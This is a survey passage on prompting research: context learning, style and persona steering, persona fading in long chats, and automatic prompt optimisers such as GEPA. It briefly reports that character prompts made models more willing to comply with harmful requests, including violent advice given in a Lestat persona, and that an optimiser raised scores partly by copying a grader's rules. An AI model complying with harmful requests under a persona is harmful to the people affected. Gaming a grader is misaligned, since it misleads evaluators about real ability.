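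Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make better use of prompts. The AllSpark Team generated about 9,600 questions on rewritten public documents and collected answers from Qwen3.8. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with 35 billion weights, on those answers. The smaller model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent. Further training that rewarded it for meeting requirements raised the score to 24.6 per cent, slightly above Qwen3.8's. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 20.4, so the training did not work by adding general knowledge.

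The training documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, which may have helped. But the model also improved on CL-bench Life, from 8.4 to 13.8 per cent, and on a separate test of following instructions. The failures on CL-bench therefore come partly from habits that training can change, and Zhong and colleagues' lists of rules show that a prompt can partly make up for them too.

Adding missing facts to a prompt requires knowing which facts the model lacks. Provision-based prompt optimisation, a method from November 2025, automatically identifies missing domain facts and adds them to the prompt. A person can read and correct these facts, which is impossible with a nonsensical prompt such as "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid". Stating a fact can also help a model recall something its weights already encode, so a higher score does not prove that the weights lacked the fact.

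### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

In some CL-bench contexts, the experts altered real events and definitions, so a model has to follow the text even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. The overall score combines these contexts with entirely invented ones, so it does not show how often models answer from their training instead of the text.

The AllSpark Team's documents give a rough indication of how well models use new facts in a prompt. The team had GLM-5.2 rewrite 3,515 public documents with different names, numbers and section numbering. One model had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but its score fell to nearly zero after the rewrite because its memorised answers no longer fitted. In general, models used the rewritten documents fairly well when the prompt included them. About 67 per cent of the generated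 questions passed the team's check at the first attempt, meaning that a model met at least 60 per cent of the requirements with the altered document and far fewer without it.

A question also failed the check if it was too easy without the document, so the remaining third does not measure how often models stuck to their memory. The team also preferred documents from the previous six months, so a model may have had no memory to overcome. A direct test would be to ask a model the same question with the original fact in the prompt and then with an altered one, and compare how often it gives the answer in the text.

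On the Bayesian account, the outcome should depend on the strength of the evidence on each side. For instance, a clear statement that the document is a fictional law should make it easier for a model to set aside the real one. The chess example suggests that habits of style can also be hard to override, since chess moves are usually written in notation.

### Length, retrieval and repeated reading

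Scores tend to be lower on longer contexts. On CL-bench, every model Dou and colleagues examined did worse as inputs grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate fell by more than 20 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. The drop was much smaller in Qi and colleagues' study of everyday material, where the share of requirements met was only 1.1 to 4.3 points lower in the longest quarter of contexts than in the shortest. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because a small drop on each requirement becomes a large one when an answer has to meet all of them. Longer texts may also come with harder tasks, so length may account for only part of the decline.

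One remedy is to put only the relevant passages in the prompt. This worked well for translation into Kalamang, where the short selection of example sentences used less than 1 per cent of the text and scored 38.9, compared with 34.4 for the whole book. It did not work on CL-bench. A search for passages that resemble the question will find the description of an event but can easily miss a rule about labels that appears in another chapter and applies to every answer. Retrieval is therefore safer for looking up separate facts than for applying rules that hold throughout a text.

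More elaborate methods can use far more tokens. On CL-bench Life, answering directly took about 25,000 tokens per task and solved 14.6 per cent of tasks, averaged over the four models. Qi and colleagues' full method took 123,000 tokens and solved 21.0 per cent. Another method, in which copies of a model practise on the context and write down what they learn, took 2.8 million tokens and solved 17.5 per cent. Such practice would make more sense if many users asked about the same text, because it could be done once for all of them.

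Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the text has to be in the prompt again for every new conversation. Translating 1,000 sentences in separate requests takes about 100 million tokens of input with the whole Kalamang grammar in each prompt, compared with 800,000 with the short selections. A fine-tuned translation model needs only the sentences. But anyone can correct a mistake in the grammar file before the next request, while a model that learned the mistake in fine-tuning needs more training to unlearn it.

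## Experiments on steering style and personality by prompt

Prompts are good at making a model sound enthusiastic, because its training text contains plenty of enthusiasm and the prompt doesn't have to supply missing facts. Researchers have compared prompts with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs, without changing its weights. Prompts usually do better when the request is specific. They have more trouble changing how a model acts, changing one trait without affecting others, and keeping up a character over a long conversation.

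### From a general attitude to a particular word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark with requests at three levels of specificity. Level 1 names something to express, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 adds a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and level 3 requires a particular wording, such as "hooray". The benchmark covers sentiment, personality and language features. In the personality domain, one series goes from expressing autonomy, to expressing it through self-directed choices, to using the word "self-authored". Each domain has eight requests per level, with 30 test questions for each request.

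GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every response three marks from 0 to 4, for expressing the requested concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which also runs from 0 to 4:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A low mark on any of the three sharply lowers this score. For example, marks of 4, 4 and 1 give a score of 2, although their ordinary average is 3. A method therefore scores badly if it forces enthusiasm into every sentence until the text stops making sense.

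The table shows scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains. DiffMean and RePS are two kinds of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal signals while it writes. DiffMean's vector is the model's average signals on answers with the concept minus its average signals on answers without it. RePS trains its vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without.

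| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Prompting scored near 3.0 at every level. Activation steering did as well at level 1 but scored lower than prompting as the requests became more specific, and DiffMean almost never produced the required wording. A Llama and a Qwen model of similar size showed the same pattern. Although the scores for prompting were nearly constant, the instruction added about 1.8 points at level 1 and about 3 points at level 3, because models often sound somewhat enthusiastic without any instruction but hardly ever write "hooray".

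A score of 3 out of 4 still allows for some errors. Xu and colleagues used the judge model at level 3 too, where a text search could have checked whether the required word appeared, so it is hard to tell how often the models left it out. Larger current models would probably omit it less often than these, which have 7 to 9 billion weights.

### Where in a response a prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined the internal signals of several small models to find out why prompting works better. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction and ran the model over the same text with and without that instruction. The difference between the two sets of internal signals shows the prompt's effect at each token. The effect was strong at some tokens and barely noticeable at others. When the instruction was to flatter the user, the effect was strongest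 at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could become more or less flattering. For instance, the word after "Your plan is" largely determines whether praise follows, while the second half of a long word is already determined by the first half.

Common steering methods push equally hard everywhere. They replace the internal signals a at each token by

a + αz

where the vector z stands for the trait and α for the strength of the push. This could explain the failures at level 3. A word like "hooray" belongs in one or two places, and an even push strong enough to produce it there would also disturb the rest of the text.

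Heyman and Vandeputte then built an imitation of prompting that varies the push:

a + α λ(a) z

Here λ(a) is a non-negative number that a small added component calculates from the current signals. The component was trained to reproduce the internal effect of successful prompts, leaving out responses where prompting had failed or produced incoherent text. Because of this selection, it may outperform the prompts it imitates.

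The method outscored prompting on two of three benchmarks. In tests of evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, with coherence matched to that of prompting, it scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On two Llama models it led by about one point. On AxBench, which has 500 concepts per model and a scale from 0 to 2, it scored 0.87 against prompting's 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.12 against 1.08 on Gemma 2 9B.

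Prompting remained stronger on the third benchmark, IFEval, which tests formatting instructions such as "Include two sections". Gemma 2 9B followed 86 per cent of these instructions from a prompt and 72 per cent from the best version of the imitation. On three smaller models, the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. A single vector for "sections" cannot encode how many sections the user wants. Combining the methods worked better than either alone and raised Gemma 2 9B to 93 per cent.

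Uneven pushing is probably only part of the explanation. In Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests, an even push at every layer also beat the prompt on two of the three models. Later layers seem to redistribute an even push so that its effect resembles that of a prompt. The uneven version had a much clearer advantage when they limited the push to one layer, where it raised the persona score of Llama 3.1 8B from 50 to 75.

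Both studies mostly used judge models to grade single replies, and most of the traits they tested have familiar names. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether prompting can produce a tone that is hard to put into words, or several traits at once. Grading a reply for signs of boldness also doesn't show whether the model would make bold decisions.

### Saying and doing

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality prompts to twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, the prompt described an agreeable character. The models filled in a personality questionnaire and took a sycophancy test, in which a model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. Switching sides counts as sycophantic.

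The researchers calculated how well each result predicted whether the prompt included the agreeable character. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it did by 37 to 81, depending on the prompt's wording. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4, so sycophancy was almost no use as a predictor. Prompting with a character who had strong self-control also had a clear effect on questionnaire answers, but not on a card game that measures risk-taking.

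These figures measure how easy the prompt is to detect, which is not quite the same as how much the behaviour changed. The expected link between trait and behaviour is also debatable. Agreeableness predicts sycophancy in people, but a kind and cooperative character has no obvious reason to give up a moral view.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared self-description with behaviour more directly, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. It measured behaviour with the same card game and a similar one with balloons. In the card game, a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that most add points but a few bring a large loss. It measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

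Most of their experiments used activation steering, but they also put the same descriptions into system prompts. Some prompts described a kind of person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure". Others gave instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Each had a cautious counterpart. Write b for the difference between the risky and the cautious prompt in the log-odds of a risky choice, and s for the corresponding difference in the questionnaires. The behavioural share is

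b / (|b| + |s|)

A share of 0.5 means that behaviour and self-description moved equally far, and a share of 0.15 means that self-description moved almost six times as far as behaviour. The median share was 0.51 for instructions about the game and 0.15 for descriptions of a person.

None of the 28 combinations of prompt and model had a negative share, so even a description of a thrill-seeker moved behaviour in the intended direction. Prompts also had more effect than activation steering at its standard strength, by a median factor of 11. Personality prompts therefore influence behaviour, but much less than the models' descriptions of themselves suggest. To make a model take fewer risks with a budget, stating a spending limit would work better than calling the model cautious. The same distinction matters for prompts that tell a model to be fair or to play a character from a particular country.

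The log-odds of turning over many cards and of agreeing with a questionnaire item are not quite in the same unit, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.15 is more informative than either number alone. The balloon game is a weaker test than the card game because the models put only about 4 per cent of their probability on valid answers. The models also had to answer immediately. A model that reasoned first might infer that a thrill-seeker would turn over more cards, but neither study tested this. People show a similar gap. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's questionnaire answers about risk correlated only weakly with their behaviour in such games.

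### Changes nobody asked for

Prompting a model for one change often causes others. When Han and colleagues prompted models to play a character with strong self-control, conscientiousness predicted the use of that prompt better than self-reported self-control did, although the prompt was not meant to target conscientiousness. Lower openness and agreeableness also predicted it. These effects come from a regression on six related traits, so they do not show exactly how much each score changed.

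Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects with fixed formulas rather than a judge model. They asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts, and calculated each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a space with four dimensions, and a request is an arrow from the original to the target. The measure of side effects is

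orthogonality = sideways movement / total movement

where sideways means at right angles to the arrow. A rewrite that moves exactly as far sideways as forwards scores 0.71. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718.

This figure overstates unrequested changes because the main test used requests to change three attributes at once. If a model made only one of three equally large requested changes and left everything else alone, its orthogonality would still be 0.82.

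When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Reading difficulty and formality usually go together in ordinary writing. The model's rewrites also ended up further from the target when the two had to move in opposite directions (median distance 0.535) than when they had to move in the same direction (0.404).

The Bayesian account of prompting would predict this, since writing that is both difficult and informal is presumably rare in the training text. By the same reasoning, a character with an unusual combination of traits, such as a meticulous daredevil, should be harder to produce than a familiar type. However, Chang and colleagues tested only properties of texts, not characters.

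Chang and colleagues tried prompting Llama 3.1 8B more carefully by telling it to change only what was requested, explaining how to make the change, and asking for an account of its edits. Some of these prompts brought the size of the requested change closer to the target, but side effects remained severe. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped more. This gave the small model a median distance of 0.404 from the target, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. Llama could therefore produce better rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt.

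In a test with only reading difficulty and formality, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from the requested result from 0.300 to 0.119, while picking the best of 128 attempts by the original model reduced it to 0.210. Average orthogonality, which measures side effects, did not improve. This was partly because the original model had returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text counts as having no side effects. The tests did not include the leading models of 2026, which may control these attributes better.

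### Fading over long conversations

A system prompt stays in the input throughout a conversation, but its influence can weaken. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds and consisted of either interview questions for the character or ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from the very beginning to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

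The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster in those with ordinary requests. The answers became more like those the same model gave without a character, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41 per cent between the first round and the last. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a measurable amount. None of the conversations came close to the maximum input length, so the full description of the character was still in the models' input.

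A judge model graded most of the answers. On a sample of 250 ratings, its agreement with one of the researchers was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The count of word patterns does not depend on the judge, which makes the finding more reliable. The conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so few users would see the full effect.

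But fading can start much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B converse with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt declines as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive half of it in a 400-token input but only 0.2 per cent in a 100,000-token input. This dilution resembles Yu and colleagues' theorem about short prompts and long answers.

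Length cannot be the only cause, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that ordinary requests weakened the characters more than interview questions did, even after adjusting for the number of tokens. An interview repeatedly prompts the model to speak in character, and those answers then serve as examples for later ones. A request for a recipe or a travel plan calls for the style that fine-tuning rewarded, so each answer adds an example of the default assistant's style instead.

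Whether fading does harm depends on the prompt's purpose. A tutor told to ask questions may gradually start giving away the answers. But the characters initially made models worse at following general instructions and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and both problems tended to shrink as interviews went on. When asked how to cause someone the most pain, Gemma 3 27B gave violent advice in the character of Lestat at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

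The default personality that developers train into a model can also drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites work by Lu and colleagues, who identified a direction in models' internal signals and called it the Assistant Axis. Models moved along it during long conversations, particularly when the user was vulnerable or the conversation became self-reflective.

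## What automatic prompt search leaves uncorrected

Most of the experiments described so far used a few prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, so where those prompts failed to change a model's behaviour, better ones might have worked. Prompt optimisers partly address this problem by trying many prompts to find ones that raise a score, such as the share of correct answers or the similarity between a model's survey answers and those of people in a given country. Errors that remain after such a search are more likely to reflect real limits of prompting.

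### Reading the failures and rewriting

Researchers call an optimiser reflective when a language model reads the failures and rewrites the prompt in ordinary English. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that later studies often use for comparison. GEPA starts with a simple prompt, learns from failures on a set of practice tasks, and uses a separate set of selection tasks to choose between prompts.

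In each round, GEPA runs the model on a few practice tasks and records its intermediate steps, answers, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message. GEPA gives this record to a language model, which identifies missing or misleading instructions and writes a new version of the prompt. GEPA then runs the new version on the same practice tasks and discards it if the score is no better. Otherwise, GEPA tests it on all the selection tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for further revision. When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the selection tasks.

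GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from the candidates that achieve the top score on at least one selection task, favouring those that lead on many. If it always revised the current best prompt, the search could get stuck refining a single idea. Suppose prompt A solves six of eight tasks and prompt B solves only the other two. GEPA then picks A three-quarters of the time, but it picks B the rest of the time because B may contain a useful instruction that A lacks.

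The resulting prompts are readable. In one task, a model had to search for documents twice to answer a question. The original prompt was a single line asking for a search query, given the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA's version explains that the second search should look for what is still missing. For example, if the question asks for the population of a whole region and the summary covers only one parish, the query should name the region.

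### Prompting against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues' strongest evidence for prompting is a comparison with reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that makes high-scoring answers more probable. They applied both methods to Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
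| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning. It also needed only 1,839 to 7,051 attempts at the tasks, while reinforcement learning needed 24,000. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to richer feedback. Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a number, while GEPA can use information about why the attempt failed.

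Nearly two thirds of GEPA's average gain comes from the two document tasks, where a one-line prompt had left most of the job unexplained. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, where the task was already clear and the model needed to be more accurate. This kind of reinforcement learning can run to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the comparison shows that prompting improves faster at first, but not that it would stay ahead with a larger budget.

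The gains also depend on the set-up. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's AIME 2025 score from 49.3 to 59.3. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) ran GEPA with the same model and competition, starting from a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking. Averaged over 64 attempts at each problem, the score rose only from 47.1 to 49.1. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 66.1 to 67.7. They ran the optimiser only once per benchmark, so another run might have found a better prompt.

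### The best of many prompts

Trying many prompts makes it likely that one of them will look good by luck. Suppose 36 prompts are all as good as the original, and each measured score has an independent random error of about one percentage point. The highest-scoring one will then appear about two points better than the original on average.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* compares reported gains with this kind of chance baseline. The 2026 study tested 36 prompts on a collection of online comments and measured accuracy on the group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt raised that accuracy by 0.019, less than the 0.027 that the best of 36 equally good prompts would have gained by chance. A reported gain from an optimiser therefore means little unless the researchers report how many prompts they tried or retest the winning prompt on new tasks.

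### Three kinds of room for improvement

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four families of optimiser, including GEPA, on eight tasks. They mostly used qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and ran some of the tests on OpenAI's gpt-6. On qwen3.8-flash, no optimiser produced a statistically significant gain. They explain this result by noting that a model may have room to improve because it lacks knowledge or ability, has too little space for its output, or gets the format or rules of the task wrong. They conclude that optimising a prompt helps only with format and rules.

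One experiment tested the effect of output length by cutting the model off after 150 tokens. The model's score fell to 0.15, and none of six ways of choosing a prompt raised the score. The obvious remedy is to raise the token limit.

A prompt can also cause responses to be cut off before the answer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers with responses limited to 200 tokens. On HotpotQA, the new prompts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 percentage points, but they also made the model reason before giving its answer in the required format. As a result, 14 to 47 per cent of responses ended before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the cut-offs disappeared and accuracy rose further.

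Yang and Li tested missing knowledge with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. All six methods scored between 0.388 and 0.412 but got only two or three of 30 answers correct, so the score evidently includes credit for other things, such as format. GEPA added rules about chemical notation and physics to the prompt, but they did not improve results on new questions.

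Thirty questions are too few to rule out a useful gain. If a prompt doubled the number of correct answers from three to six without losing any, a standard paired test would still give a p-value of 0.25, far from significant. A further round with 100 questions also showed no significant difference between GEPA's prompt and the original.

The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is stronger because it rests on 190 questions. Five methods scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and 28 rounds of GEPA produced no revision worth keeping. Yang and Li attribute the remaining errors to missing knowledge, but they did not test separately whether the weights contained the relevant facts. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models often encode facts they fail to recall, so some of these errors could be failures of recall or reasoning. The failed search cannot distinguish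 these from missing knowledge. Some of the other benchmarks left almost nothing to correct. The model solved all 60 AIME problems with the original prompt, so no optimiser could have improved on it.

GEPA did bring a large gain on one task, financial analysis with gpt-6, where the score rose from 0.704 to 0.844. Part of the new prompt reproduced the grader's rules, including a fixed template for the summary. GEPA had derived these rules from feedback on failed attempts. When Yang and Li removed this part, the score fell by 0.035. The remaining gain of about 0.105 came from better instructions on matters such as the order of the calculations and the meaning of accounting terms.

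The 0.035 gain is a real improvement if a customer wants summaries in that template, in which case the prompt should ask for it. If only the test requires the template, the higher score is not evidence of better financial analysis. The result also comes from one task, and Yang and Li's standard set-up has only 20 test examples. They treat differences of up to 0.01 as noise because repeated runs of the same prompt varied by about that much, but this ignores the larger uncertainty about how the prompt would perform on 20 different examples.

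Changes in the model can affect scores more than a change of prompt does. Yang and Li gave qwen3.8-flash the same GPQA prompt two days apart, and the score fell from 0.873 to 0.650. They attribute the drop to a temporary change on the provider's side. Someone testing a new prompt on the second day would probably have blamed the prompt for the drop.

### Failures that survive revision

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) tracked which kinds of error remained as an optimiser revised a prompt. Before each revision, their method runs the model on the full set of practice tasks. Another model diagnoses every wrong answer, and a program groups the diagnoses into a report of recurring types of failure. The optimiser then rewrites the prompt using this report and all the earlier ones, so it can identify which failures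 its previous changes did not fix.

GPT-5 revised the prompts for GPT-4.1, whose scores rose from 55.5 to 68.4 on HotpotQA, from 58.1 to 70.5 on LiveBench-Math and from 72.3 to 84.0 on Formula, a test of financial calculations. Many answers were still wrong. On LiveBench-Math, the most persistent problems were errors in arithmetic and algebra, misread questions and misused definitions. On Formula, they included arithmetic errors, wrong formulas for financial measures and mistakes with date conventions. On HotpotQA, the model still had trouble combining facts from several documents.

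Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that the most persistent failures are errors of reasoning rather than format. This conclusion fits the two mathematical tasks better than HotpotQA, where overlong answers and wrong forms of names also persisted. They measure persistence by counting how many revisions in a row a type of failure appears in, so a type can count as persistent even while it becomes much rarer.

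Singh and colleagues measured how often each type of error occurred. Their optimiser sorts a model's errors into categories and adds advice about the most common ones to the prompt, with an example of the mistake and how to avoid it. On two sets of problems, all but one of the six largest categories shrank after the advice was added. But the optimiser had derived its advice from these same problems, and even on them the share of AIME problems that GPT-4.1 mini solved rose only from 52.4 to 53.7 per cent. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gain was 0.6 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of those questions require specific facts, which general advice does not supply.

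Instructions such as "double-check every calculation" may reduce arithmetic errors without making each step reliable. A calculator would probably help more, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list better tools, document retrieval and fine-tuning among possible remedies. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and was not trained to think at length before answering, so newer models may make fewer such errors with any prompt.

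### Higher scores from wrong instructions

An optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, even if it is false. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given puzzles about people who either lie or tell the truth. In some, the clues do not settle whether a person is lying, so the correct answer is "unknown". One of the best prompts said that every puzzle has a definite answer and that the model should never accept "unknown" prematurely. This raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" too often, usually wrongly. The instruction arose when a second model, meant to check the answers, failed to notice that one puzzle had no definite solution.

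Melcer and colleagues also gave optimisers deliberately wrong answers to learn from. On three benchmarks, the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse than prompts based on correct answers, although the tests could reliably detect only large differences. Even after ten passes through the wrong answers, the model had not learned to reproduce them. They think the prompts help mostly by giving general advice, such as working step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. If so, the optimisers mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

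An instruction that helps with one task can hurt another. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed about 20,000 pairs of successive prompts from three optimisers and report that improvements on one benchmark often fail to carry over to others. On arithmetic word problems, revisions that added phrases such as "make sure to" did about 10 percentage points worse in accuracy than other revisions. On logic problems, revisions that asked for brevity did about 8 points worse, possibly because they discouraged the model from writing out its steps.

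These are correlations, and optimisers may add more instructions when a prompt is already doing badly. The arithmetic result also comes mostly from one of two benchmarks, and the models' accuracy averaged 97 per cent at the start, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. Of the many associations Gong and Wen tested, only four remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Moving a prompt to a different model for the same task seems to work better. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts that GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. This makes sense if most of the gain comes from describing the task well, since a good description should help any capable model.

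### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Some of the errors that remain are on tasks the model can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times.

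The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 per cent of its answers right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times. This figure was 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which got 91.2 per cent of single answers right. Among the twelve best models, between 61 and 85 per cent of the groups with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four versions. The model solved the other three on all six attempts, so it could do that kind of task.

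However, when errors are rare, we should expect most groups with a failure to have only one. If a model had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each of the four versions, this would be true of 92 per cent of those groups. Failures on the four versions were only weakly related, which is better evidence against missing ability. A model that could not count objects should fail all four versions of a counting question, and this seldom happened.

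A model can be unreliable by giving different answers to the same question or by getting different results on similar questions. GPT-6.2 Astra shows almost none of the first kind of unreliability. It would get a question right at least once in four attempts 97.9 per cent of the time, and all four times 97.5 per cent of the time, so it either always solved or always failed nearly every question, and asking again would hardly help. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, the figures were 83.6 and 52.6 per cent, so it often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

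Kelly and colleagues did not test whether users can fix these errors by rewording the question. Their versions of a question change names, the order of clauses or the picture, and sometimes the correct answer, so they are not pure rewordings. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group of four about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which suggests that it was harder than the other three. The benchmark overstates how often models fail everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly.

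About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, which better wording may not fix. When Gemini 4 Carbon thought longer, the share of groups it would solve every time rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for visual ones. Prompting seems more likely to fix the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a riddle when the question had changed a crucial detail. A warning to look for such changes might help, but the models in this test received no instructions besides the question.

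Ordinary rewording seems to have little effect on clear requests. When Melcer and colleagues had a model rephrase prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy did not improve significantly, which agrees with Calderon and colleagues' comparison of formal and conversational questions. A deliberate search, however, can find wording that sharply lowers accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find irrelevant additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent when the instructions included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so the extra text seems to have disrupted the model's handling of the format more than its mathematics.

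### What a failed search proves

When an optimiser finds no improvement, a better prompt may still exist, because the result comes from a single search with a particular budget and set of sample tasks. Deciding whether a better prompt exists is NP-complete in general.

Different optimisers do in fact reach very different results on the same task. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared four of them on Formula, with GPT-4.1 as the model under test and GPT-5-mini writing the revisions. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

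| Optimiser | Initial prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective Prompt Tuning | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| GEPA | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| MIPRO | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| ACE | 71.1 | 85.0 |

GEPA left errors that other prompting methods could correct. ACE, which collects strategies and lessons in a growing list and inserts them into the prompt, corrected many of them. Reflective Prompt Tuning also reached 84.0 per cent when the stronger GPT-5 wrote the revisions.

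The search strategy matters even when everything else is equal. Agrawal and colleagues found that a version of GEPA that always revised the current best prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 30.4, while the standard version raised it to 38.6. On Yang and Li's financial task, another optimiser, ESPO, found no prompt that improved gpt-6's score, although GEPA's prompt raised it by 0.14.

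The GPQA result is more convincing than most null results because several methods failed on the same 190 questions. Fine-tuning the same model would be a useful further test. If it corrected errors that many prompt searches had left, that would suggest the network could do the task but prompts could not easily make it do so. In the GEPA study, the AIME score was 38 per cent after reinforcement learning and 32 per cent with the optimised prompt, which suggests the same, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

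## Bias tests after the model is told to be fair

Telling a model to be fair removes nearly all the measurable bias in some tests. In others it changes little, widens the gap between groups or leads the model to reject every applicant. The result depends on the model, the wording and what the test counts as bias. For example, a prompt can halve a model's gender bias while the same occupations remain the most biased.

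### The pronoun test

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains a pronoun and two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. An invented example is "The carpenter phoned the receptionist because she had found the keys." Either person could have found the keys, so a model that matches "she" with the receptionist and "he" with the carpenter is relying on a stereotype. In half of the sentences, the wording leaves only one possible answer, as in "The carpenter thanked the receptionist and gave her the keys."

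The researchers calculated a selection bias for each of 40 occupations:

selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

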